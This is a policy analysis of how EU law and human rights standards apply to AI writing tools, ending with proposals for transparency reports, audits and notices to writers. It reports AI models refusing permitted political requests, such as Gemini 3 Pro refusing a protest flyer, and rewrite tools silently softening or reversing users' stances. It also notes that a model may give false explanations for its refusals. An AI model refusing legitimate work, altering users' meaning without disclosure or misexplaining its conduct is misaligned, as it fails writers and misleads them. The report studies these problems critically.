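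Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT is a hosting service, because it stores what users type. If they are right, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act would require OpenAI to give a reason for deleting a saved chat that broke its terms. A lawyer might argue that the article also covers refusals, because a refusal withholds part of the service. It would still not cover a mild rewrite.

The Digital Services Act assumes that an intermediary is essentially neutral towards the content it handles and has no editorial responsibility for it, but a chatbot creates most of its output itself. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, describes this underlying problem in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*.

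The risk assessment is the most promising duty for examining speech norms. Article 34 of the DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires very large services to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, companies must also consider their terms and how they enforce them, and allow for regional and linguistic differences. A tool that refuses a request in one language but accepts it in another would be an obvious subject for this assessment.

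Outsiders then check the company's work, although companies select their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get data. Those who pass official vetting can request data to study systemic risk, while others, including researchers at nonprofits, can get whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Public data would reveal little about drafting, because chats are private. Vetted researchers could ask for a company's own tests of how its model edits political texts. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm news publishers.

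### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to join the group (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Google had declared 364 million for Search and Microsoft 119 million for Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' methods. The ChatGPT figure counts only people who used its search function, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine call "only a slice" of its European users.

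News reports give different dates for when the new duties begin. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives OpenAI until the end of November, and PPC Land gives it until the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". This matches the DSA, which counts the period from when the Commission notifies the company. The November date is probably a miscount, since Stanciuc's article mentions four months.

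OpenAI therefore did not yet have to meet these duties in early December 2026. Its first risk assessment is due when they begin, and it must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

### Whether drafting and editing count

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which leaves open how much of it the designation covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* describes a narrow reading, based on reporting by Politico. The DSA's strictest duties should apply when a user asks for the names of candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, also thinks that risks connected to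 the chatbot itself fall outside those duties.

The user count supports the narrow reading, because OpenAI crossed the threshold on search use alone. Some earlier designations also support it. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the audience for its broadcasting feature, Channels.

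But Vermeulen and Lemoine favour a broader reading. Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems", and they think the chat function is arguably such a system. Even if it isn't, they argue, the assessment must cover how OpenAI designs and uses the model, from its training data to the ranking of its output, because those choices affect the information millions of people see.

ChatGPT's design makes it hard to separate search from chat. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT searches the web automatically when a question calls for it. Suppose the tenant asks it to look up the rules on rent deposits and write a post about them. The draft would contain search results, so the duties should apply to it. If the tenant then types "make it friendlier", the same model rewrites the post without searching. It would be odd if the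 duties applied to the first version but not the second.

A request that never involves the web is a harder case. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even without web access, since it answers questions from what it learned in training. That argument fits a user who asks when a treaty was signed, but hardly fits one who pastes in a finished letter and asks for corrected punctuation. The "related system" argument is stronger for editing requests, because a bias in the shared model could affect both search answers and edits.

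Nobody outside the Commission could settle this when the decision was announced, because the Commission had not published the full text. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI's obligations for the chat function would be "guesswork" until it did. PPC Land reports that the Commission can investigate "any related system", so its first formal questions to OpenAI may show how broadly it reads the designation.

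The DSA more easily covers writing features inside social networks. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is. The Commission had also said that large AI models could fall under the DSA as part of a service it had already designated. X and LinkedIn are designated platforms, so Article 34 should require them to consider any rewrite button they offer. Microsoft Word, Gmail and Claude aren't on the Commission's list, so Article 34 doesn't apply to them, however much text they reword.

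### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to AI models and systems, so it covers writing tools whether or not they search the web or host anything. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, so Tsirtsis and colleagues are out of date in describing it as not yet in force. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and The Next Web reports that enforcement started a year later, with the Commission questioning companies about their security procedures.

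Article 53 requires developers of these models to document how they trained and tested them, including evaluation results. They must also inform companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. A company adding a rewrite button would benefit from a warning if the model tends to soften criticism. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether developers have to test for such a tendency or disclose it. Even if they do, writers would see neither the documentation, which goes to regulators on request, nor the other information, which goes to companies that build on the model.

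Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a bias in edited text would count as a systemic risk, because they take the term to mean illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads at scale.

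The Act's definition is wider than that, since it includes significant effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Biased editing probably isn't specific to those capabilities, because it also appears in smaller models such as Gemma 3 12B, which almost certainly took far less computing power to train than the threshold.

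Regulators also have other priorities. According to The Next Web, the Commission's expert group singled out the dangers of nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Manipulation is the most relevant to writing tools, but it usually implies intent, and nobody seems to have intended the shifts in Gemma's edits. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticised the guidance for focusing more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

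The Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as "high-risk", which subjects them to much stricter requirements, including testing for bias. A general writing tool doesn't have that purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the Act could apply if research showed that such tools influence voters, but the wording refers to what a system is intended to do, so proof of an effect might not be enough.

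Article 50, on labelling, applies from 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted, and the Commission has published guidelines on complying with it. The article requires makers of AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, but this requirement exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the user's input. The exemption makes sense for a spelling checker, but a company could lose it if its grammar button regularly changed people's arguments. A test of whether edits preserve meaning would therefore have legal as well as scientific uses.

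Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to tell readers when it has generated or altered text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A housing charity that automatically published AI-written articles about rent law would need to label them, but a newspaper columnist who checked an AI-edited draft with an editor would not need a label. The tenant wouldn't need one either, because the duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use.

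The exception is reasonable if the aim is to identify text that no human has checked. It is less helpful for the effects Röttger and colleagues measured, because readers got a distorted impression of the writers even though the writers had approved the AI version. A label wouldn't correct that impression anyway, because readers would learn that AI was involved but not what it had changed.

### How large the accountability gap is

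Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that biased edits are problematic but legal in the EU, and call this a "severe accountability gap". They doubt that judges would treat such edits as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. They argue that a slanted edit doesn't clearly violate a human right and isn't disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. They also want more research on whether biased edits harm free expression, public debate or voting before anyone assumes that the law applies.

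They are right that neither law forbids a tool from favouring one side, but their reading of Article 34 seems too strict. A company has to assess "foreseeable" negative effects on the exercise of freedom of expression, so it can't wait for someone to prove a violation. Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading is closer to the text on this point, though their examples are mostly about which sources ChatGPT selects and cites. Applying it to edits also requires accepting that a tool can harm free expression by changing what people appear to think, even when they approve the words.

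The evidence of distortion and directional bias makes that step reasonable for a risk assessment. A company would struggle to call such effects unforeseeable once researchers had published them. However, the assessment must be proportionate to a risk's severity and likelihood. OpenAI could measure the bias, find it small and reasonably decide to do very little.

Much also depends on which risks regulators and researchers choose to pursue. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the DSA's list of risks as broad and ambiguous, and reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main ones. Slanted edits could fit several of the list's categories and still get little attention.

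Tsirtsis and colleagues also object that the EU may not enforce its rules against powerful American companies. Its enforcement record is mixed. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its advertising records. In May 2026, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The Temu case took about two years from designation to fine, and illegal products are much easier to identify than biased text.

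A writer who suspects bias can complain to a regulator in the country where they used the service, according to the DSA's recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of the law) in the text published by the Council of the EU. Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties, however, so an Irish or French regulator could pass on a complaint about slanted edits but not order OpenAI to assess them.

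The gap is therefore smaller for features on X and LinkedIn than for ChatGPT, and largest for writing tools that the Commission hasn't designated. Part of the gap may be worth keeping, because a law against biased edits would require a public authority to define neutrality. A duty to measure and explain the bias gives officials less power over what people write, although they still have to judge whether the company has measured it properly.

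### The human rights test

Human rights law offers a standard that doesn't depend on how a service is classified. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. A government that wants to restrict this right has to show three things:

- **Legality:** the restriction is in a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
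- **Legitimate aim:** it protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity:** no milder measure would work, and the cost to expression is proportionate to the benefit.

The treaty binds states. For companies, the main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. But the principles aren't a treaty, so a writer can't take a company to court simply for ignoring them.

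The Oversight Board's study of refusals draws on two of these principles. Principle 23 asks companies to look for ways to honour human rights when they face conflicting demands, such as a government's order to suppress criticism. Principle 19 extends a company's responsibility to harm linked to it through a business relationship. The Board takes this to mean that a model's developer should help the companies building on the model understand when government pressure affects its answers. A firm that sells a writing tool could then find out, for example, why the tool won't criticise a particular king.

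The test needs some adjustment before it fits a company. A company can't pass laws, so the equivalent of legality is a published rule that lets users predict what the tool will do. The treaty's list of legitimate aims fits less well, because a company may keep its product out of politics just to avoid trouble, and that motive isn't on the list. Companies and their staff also have their own interests in free expression. Applied literally, the test would condemn many harmless business decisions, so failing it is a reason to ask a company for an explanation, not proof of wrongdoing.

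### One refusal and one edit

Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thai law when it refused the Oversight Board's request for a flyer protesting against Thailand's king, although the Board had sent the request from Australia.

The refusal fits poorly with the requirement of legality. Like several of its competitors, Google tells users not to break local laws. But a person in Australia who criticises the Thai king isn't breaking Australian law, so that instruction gives a user there no reason to expect a refusal.

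Shielding a ruler from criticism isn't a legitimate aim either. The Board cites the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty and considers laws punishing criticism of governments incompatible with it. Protecting the user from prosecution is a better reason, since the model might have assumed the user was in Thailand.

But refusing wasn't necessary to protect the user. The model could have asked where the protest would take place, or written the flyer with a warning about Thai law. If Thailand did require Google to block such text, Principle 23 would favour limiting the block to users in Thailand and telling them about it. Social media companies already comply with some orders by blocking a post in only one country.

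In the invented example of the tenant's post, the tool's edit toned down the criticism of both the landlord and the council.

This may not restrict the tenant's expression at all, since the tenant can still post the original. If the tenant had asked for a politer version, or had seen and accepted each change, there would be no restriction to justify. The test is relevant if the tenant asked only for tidier prose and the tool softened the accusation without flagging the change.

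On those facts, the edit would fail the first part of the test if the tool were ChatGPT, because OpenAI's published rule is to change only what the user asked to change. Replacing the word "crook" has a legitimate aim, because the treaty allows restrictions that protect reputations. That aim doesn't justify softening the criticism of the council, which is political speech about a public body and gets especially strong protection. Rewriting also wasn't the only option, because the tool could have kept "crook" and added a note about the risk of a defamation suit.

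The test is much less useful for the small shifts that researchers have measured across thousands of posts. If a tool moves the average post slightly towards one side, there may be no single edit that anyone would call a restriction. The treaty separately protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and allows no exceptions. But the UN committee's guidance on that right mainly addresses coercion, and a suggestion that a writer can reject isn't coercion, even if it influences the writer unnoticed. Article 34 of the DSA is better suited to this problem because it covers foreseeable effects across a whole service, without requiring anyone to identify a specific sentence as the cause.

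## Designing a transparency report and having it audited

An assessment of how a tool affects expression is of little use to the public unless the company publishes it. Social media platforms have published transparency reports for years, at first by choice and later under German and EU law. The makers of writing tools can learn from what went wrong with those reports.

### What platform reports revealed and where they misled

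The best-known voluntary standard is the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics drew up in 2018 and revised in 2021. The original version asked platforms to publish how many posts they removed and how many accounts they suspended, to notify the people affected, and to let them appeal. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) cites a study that compared large platforms' reports with the revised version and found only partial compliance overall, although Snapchat complied fully.

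Germany made reporting compulsory with its Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took effect in October 2017. The DSA has since largely replaced it. Under NetzDG, a social network had to report if it received more than 100 complaints about illegal content in a calendar year, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* records that in the first reports, Twitter counted 265,000 complaints, YouTube 215,000 and Facebook only 1,704. Germany's justice ministry attributed Facebook's low figure to a complaint form that was complicated and hard to find.

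Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, called Facebook's count inconclusive for much the same reason, and found that the reports had too little substance to show the law's effect. The maker of a writing tool could also keep its complaint count low by hiding the button for reporting a bad edit.

The DSA requires platforms to publish regular reports with totals and to send a "statement of reasons" for each restriction to a public database run by the European Commission. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Transparency* that earlier reports gave only totals covering six months or more, so outsiders learned little about individual decisions. But a statement of reasons contains only details such as the type of content and the rule it broke, so nobody outside the company can read the post and judge whether the platform was right to remove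 it.

The Commission introduced common templates for the reports in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' first reports on those templates with the 630 million statements the same platforms had sent to the database for the second half of 2025. The two records describe the same moderation, so they should roughly agree. For some platforms, they did not:

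| Platform and type of action | Public database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, own initiative | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| YouTube, own initiative (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, own initiative | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn, own initiative | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat, after a notice of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

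Even Snapchat, which had complied fully with the Santa Clara Principles, gave enormously different figures in the two records. One record had the higher figure for one type of action and the lower figure for the other. The researchers could not tell which record was right, or whether the differences came from error or from a different way of counting. Without the second record, nobody would have known there was a problem.

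Measures of accuracy were just as hard to interpret. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of user posts. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches, so taken literally, YouTube's software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 rule-breaking posts. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements, which suggests that the two figures measure different things. It also reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user posts. This is compatible with a very low recall, because most posts break no rule and leaving a harmless post alone counts as an accurate decision.

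The DSA requires platforms to report accuracy but doesn't define it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains how a platform could exploit this by defining accuracy as the share of removals not reversed on appeal, then granting fewer appeals to raise its score. Rechecking a random sample of decisions would cost more but give a more independent figure. The paper is theoretical, and Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who wrote it, all work for Meta, which has to file these reports.

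They also suggest a simple check that needs no sample. When a platform grants an appeal, it admits that the removal was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum count of its wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those decisions. It has missed its target, which allowed 30,000 errors, and the true total may be higher because most people with a wrongly removed post may never have appealed. The platform could still have met its target only if more than about 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. However, the DSA doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so there is usually none to compare the reversals with.

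*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) attributes such weaknesses partly to self-reporting, which lets companies choose what to disclose, and partly to forms that companies can complete correctly with vague answers. Compulsory reporting has still revealed a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Commission review covering two years in which users contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

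### What AI developers publish now

OpenAI already reports under the DSA, and its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 lists the actions the company may take over content: closing an account, stopping a user from sharing a conversation, blocking a search result, restricting a customised ChatGPT that a user has built, or removing a post from its forums. Neither this list nor the similar one in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, includes refusals or softened edits. The omission doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI is hiding anything, because DSA reporting is about what companies do with content that users provide.

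The 2025 report covers ChatGPT as a whole, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that the report uses the same templates as the platforms. Some of its counts could mislead in familiar ways. For example, OpenAI records warnings to users under "suspension" of the service, so a reader could easily overestimate how many people it suspended.

OpenAI received no orders from EU member states under the DSA in 2025. That figure excludes informal pressure and anything from governments outside the EU. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data, including 146 for the content of users' accounts or conversations in the first half of 2026, but not requests to change what ChatGPT writes. Officials can ask for content to be removed by using a portal described in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. The same page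 puts the search function's average monthly EU users at 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, up from the 159.1 million OpenAI had declared before the designation.

More relevant information is scattered across OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour specifications, Anthropic's published system prompts and OpenAI's release notes, but these documents describe only what a company intends. Neumann and colleagues argue that developers need to test how prompts affect a model's behaviour, including how they interact with other layers of instructions. Grok's guideline about "mainstream narratives" was public, but it took an experiment to discover that the guideline favoured pro-life claims.

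Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness is closer to what a report on speech norms needs, but it measured how models answer political requests, not how they edit. No developer is known to publish regular figures on how its tool shifts the stance of users' texts.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 types of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Many of the indicators had changed since 2024, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they once disclosed.

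The index has indicators for whether a company discloses its system prompt, a log of changes to the model, and the behaviour it permits or prohibits, but none for refusal rates by topic or changes in the stance of edited text. It measures openness, not conduct, so a high score doesn't mean a company's tool leaves people's opinions unchanged.

### Why a writing tool needs tests instead of counts

A platform can record each decision to remove a post, but when a writing tool softens a paragraph there is no separate decision to count, and often nobody at the company knows that the paragraph has changed in any important way. Recording every edit wouldn't solve this. ChatGPT receives roughly 600 million messages about writing a day, nearly as many as the statements of reasons that the eight platforms filed in six months. A database of that size would mostly contain minor corrections, such as to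 punctuation, and it would have to include people's private drafts to be useful.

Complaints wouldn't help much either, because people complain only about what they notice, and they are much less likely to notice that a tool has dropped "perhaps" than that a post is missing. The check that Agarwal and colleagues propose would still work in principle, since each confirmed complaint about a distorted edit would prove at least one mistake. But there would be so few complaints that the minimum number of mistakes they established would be close to zero, however bad the tool was.

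The report therefore has to rely on sampled tests, in which a tester gives the tool a set of texts, scores the results and publishes the method. The texts can come from public posts, which anyone can use to repeat the test, or from users' real drafts, which are more typical of actual use but private. A company could also tune its model to a public set, deliberately or not. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Part of the sample should therefore stay secret until the test is over.

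### A model report

A useful report would cover one product, one model version and one period. Averages across a company's products would hide differences like the one between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in the Oversight Board's test. The report would have six parts:

| Part | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Norms by layer | The behaviour specification, system prompt and button instructions in use; the kinds of text that filters block; habits found in tests that no written rule explains |
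| Changes since the last version | A dated list of changes to the model, prompts and filters, with results from the same tests before and after |
| Refusals by topic | How many requests it tested, how many the tool refused or evaded, and what counted as a refusal |
| Directional bias by topic | The average shift in stance, the amount of moderation, and reversals in each direction, with margins of error |
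| Government requests | Who asked for what, on what legal basis if any, and what the company changed |
| Known errors | Faults it has found but not fixed, the scoring software's error rate, and the topics and languages it did not test |

A company might reasonably withhold the exact wording of its filters. If it builds on another developer's model, it may also know little about that model's own controls. The Oversight Board wants developers to give these customers standard documentation on safety and risk. If that documentation included the developer's test results, a company that sells a rewrite button could publish them alongside its own.

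The list of changes would help outsiders interpret sudden shifts in a model's behavior. In early September 2025, Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 had begun refusing to repeat some text about medication abortion. At the time, Texas legislators were passing a bill to let people sue anyone who sends abortion drugs by mail. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI had announced nothing that explained the change. A dated log would show whether the company had altered anything that week, and even an entry reading "no known change" would be informative.

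The section on government requests follows the Oversight Board's 2026 recommendations most closely. The Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to requests that affect a model's output, from training to changes after release, and to publish a policy in advance on demands that conflict with human rights law. It had earlier asked Meta to count requests that cite national law separately from those that only allege a breach of Meta's own rules. This distinction matters for writing tools too, because an official with no law to rely on can still point out that a draft seems to break the company's policy.

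A count of government requests will miss norms that a government imposes through general rules. A Chinese provider has to pass a test that includes questions its model must refuse, yet it could truthfully report that no official had ever asked it to change an answer. The report should therefore list both individual requests and the laws that affect the tool's output.

Agarwal and colleagues want a platform to label a category "uninformative", not clean, if its records could never have revealed a missed target. Topics with too few test edits need a similar label in the model report. A tool that reverses one post in five would show no reversals in ten edits about 11% of the time, so the report should distinguish a zero based on ten edits from one based on a thousand.

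One serious objection from makers is that every politician could find something to complain about in the section on bias. Missouri's attorney general complained about a single ranking of presidents. But researchers already publish such figures without the companies' help, and a table that covers many topics and bias in both directions is harder to misuse than one embarrassing screenshot. In the United States, the First Amendment makes the bias section the riskiest part of the report to require by law, so companies there would probably have to publish it voluntarily.

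### What 60 reversals in 2,000 edits would show

Suppose a company tests its "improve" button on 2,000 different posts that take a side, half of them for and half against something. The button reverses the stance of 60. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The reversal rate is 60 / 2,000 = 3%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075

The company can therefore report a rate of 3%, give or take 0.75 percentage points (2.25% to 3.75%). If it had promised a rate below 2%, it has clearly missed its target, because the whole range is above 2%. The test can't show whether it met a target of below 3.5%, because 3.5% falls within the range.

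The figure wouldn't support a claim that the button had improved. Suppose the previous version reversed 80 of 2,000 posts, or 4%. Reversals would then have fallen by 1 point, which a press release could announce as a fall of a quarter. But the margin of error for the difference between the two versions is about 1.1 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

An overall rate of 3% also wouldn't show the rate for any particular topic. If the sample contains 100 posts on each of 20 topics, all 60 reversals could come from two of them. The button would then reverse 30% of posts on those two topics and none on the other 18, and the average would badly mislead writers who care about either of the two.

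The margin of error accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for mistakes in scoring. If the scoring software wrongly flags even 1% of the edits that kept their stance, about 20 of the 60 flagged reversals are false alarms. People can reread all 60 in an afternoon. They should also read some of the edits that the software didn't flag, since it may have missed reversals.

The company could make the same button look much better by choosing a different sample:

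- **Ordinary traffic.** Suppose only one in ten texts that people submit takes a side. A random sample of 2,000 texts would contain about 200 that the button could reverse, and 3% of 200 is 6. The company could then report a rate of 0.3%.
- **More posts from one side.** Suppose 55 of the 60 reversals happened to the 1,000 posts against something and only 5 to the 1,000 in favour. With 200 posts against and 1,800 in favour, the company would expect 11 + 9 = 20 reversals, or 1%.

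Both figures would be true. The 0.3% rate measures how often the button reverses anything at all, which is reasonable to measure but isn't what people writing about politics need to know. A company could also leave out posts that the button refused to edit, or test only in English. As Agarwal and colleagues argue in the case of platforms, someone outside the company should make these choices before the test begins.

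A company that sets a target in advance will choose an easy one if it fears missing it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the target their own staff work towards and to explain any change to it.

### Who should check the report

Four kinds of auditor could check the report. The ratings below are judgements based on how each has operated so far. Political capture means that a government or political party steers the audit to serve its own interests.

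| Auditor | Access | Independence from the company | Who pays | Privacy of drafts | Risk of political capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Full, if the contract allows it | Weak | The company | Good | Low |
| Vetted researchers | Partial and often slow | Strong | Universities and grants | Depends on safeguards | Low to moderate |
| Regulator | Full, where the law allows it | Strong | Taxpayers | Poor | High |
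| Body like the Oversight Board | The same as any customer's | Moderate to strong | Industry | Good | Low |

Paid auditors are the only ones who can easily test the finished product on real drafts. They can run the scoring software inside the company's systems and take away only the totals, so nobody reads users' private drafts. But under the DSA, companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a sample that flatters the company. Setting the sampling rules before the audit would remove much of that temptation.

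Independent researchers have produced most of what the public knows about these tools. Dai and colleagues run their refusal tests every two weeks and publish the results and code. This costs little compared with a full audit, but it depends on grants and on researchers who may move on to other work. Reviewing companies' documents takes a lot of effort. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, and Partnership on AI went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for a 2026 review of 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

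Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that from January 2027, vetted researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for internal data under the DSA, including data on whether its measures to reduce risks are adequate. Access may be slow, since Trujillo and colleagues report that researchers have faced substantial barriers to getting data from platforms under the same article. Researchers should not need private drafts for most questions, because a company's own test results, with the texts it used, would usually be enough.

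Unlike other auditors, a regulator can compel a company to answer and fine it for lying. But few people would want a government agency reading drafts of political posts, and an agency that chose the topics for a bias test could choose ones that embarrassed its opponents. The regulator should only check that the company published a report, followed the agreed method and told the truth about the results.

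The Oversight Board's study shows what a specialist body can do without special access. The Board tested ten models as a paying customer, using requests it had written itself, so no user's privacy was at risk. It also commissioned an outside review from the consultancy Duco Advisors. But it chose to test the underlying models rather than consumer products, judged them only by their outputs, and has no authority over AI developers. The Board's independent trust protects its members from pressure by Meta, though Meta's competitors might still object to being judged by a body that Meta set up. A similar body for writing tools would be more credible if several rival companies funded it.

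No single auditor does well on every point, so it is probably best to divide the work. An industry-funded body could work with researchers and writers of different political views to set the topics, definitions and sampling rules. A paid auditor would then run the tests on private drafts, while researchers ran the same tests on public posts. If the auditor found a reversal rate of 3% and the researchers found 8%, the regulator could require the company to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, since private drafts may be easier to edit than angry posts, but the company would have to provide evidence.

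## Giving writers notice, control and a way to complain

A company's report on its writing tool gives average results, even if it is well audited. The tenant writing about a landlord needs to know, before publishing, what the tool did to one particular post. The tool's maker can help at several points, starting when the tool refuses a request.

### When the tool refuses

A writer whose request is refused needs to know why and whether it is worth trying elsewhere. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to give users a "clear and specific notice" whenever a law, an explicit company policy, or formal or informal government pressure has blocked or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the jurisdiction and the restriction. Under this proposal, if Thai law was the reason Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about Thailand's king, Google would have to tell the user, even if the user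 was in Australia.

The Board made a similar recommendation to Meta, which since 2024 has told people why it removed their posts, including when a government requested the removal. But while Meta has a reason on record when it removes a post under a rule, a developer often has none when a model declines a request because of a learned tendency, and the model's own explanation may be false.

The notice should therefore come from ordinary software outside the model. If a filter blocked the request, that software can look up which one. If the model declined on its own, the honest notice may be "The model declined this request, and we know of no rule against it", with a button to report the refusal. That would at least keep writers from thinking the refusal reflects a policy that doesn't exist.

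Displaying the notice is easy, but the company first has to sort its refusals by cause. Precise notices also help people get around a filter, so a company might reasonably stay vague about refusals involving weapons while being exact about those involving political criticism. Notices will be least reliable about informal pressure, because a company that has quietly given in to an official has little reason to disclose it.

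### Warnings that apply to every text

When the tool does produce a text, the easiest notice to give is a general warning, like the reminders in ChatGPT and similar products that AI can make mistakes. Röttger and colleagues tested whether a warning about distortion would make writers more careful. They recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them the warning in a pop-up, which they had to acknowledge before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own.

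One group of 154 read about the effects that writers in the main study had liked least, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another 160 read about the effects those writers had liked most, which were clearer and more relevant writing. A third group of 185 read about both kinds, and the remaining 170 saw no warning.

Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings significantly changed either figure. Each group judged only about 500 paragraphs, so the study could have missed a change of five or six percentage points. But a warning with an effect that small would be a poor safeguard. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

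Röttger and colleagues take their result to suggest that measures aimed at users can't stop unwelcome distortions from spreading. Their evidence is too narrow to support that claim, because they tested only one kind of message, and it couldn't identify which words to change.

A general warning is weak evidence of accountability. A company can add one to every page without measuring or fixing anything, and the warning shifts the work of finding biased edits to the writer, who is least able to do it. A regulator who asks what a company has done about biased edits shouldn't accept a warning as the answer.

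### Showing what changed

Tracked changes show writers what the tool altered, which a general warning does not. If the tool strikes through "crook" and inserts "disappointing experience", the tenant can see the edit and reject it without comparing two versions line by line. The software is old and cheap. The main drawback is that writers have more to read and may end up clicking "accept all".

Tracked changes work well for small corrections but badly for a full rewrite. In an invented example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, someone writes, "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students," and the tool returns a post that begins, "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning". Ordinary tracking would mark almost the whole sentence as new, so the writer could easily miss that a cautious "might" had become a call to action.

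A better tool could flag changes of meaning, such as a removed doubt, an added claim or a softened accusation, but not routine changes to punctuation. No study covered here has tested whether this works. The software would make mistakes, and writers would soon ignore it if it flagged every second line. A fair trial would give some writers the edited text with no marks, some ordinary tracked changes, and some a text with changes of meaning flagged. It would record which group restored what the tool had removed, and whether readers got a more accurate impression of that group.

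The tool could also show writers how readers are likely to see them. Röttger and colleagues built software that predicts this, though they used it for another purpose and never showed writers the predictions.

### Correcting or rewriting

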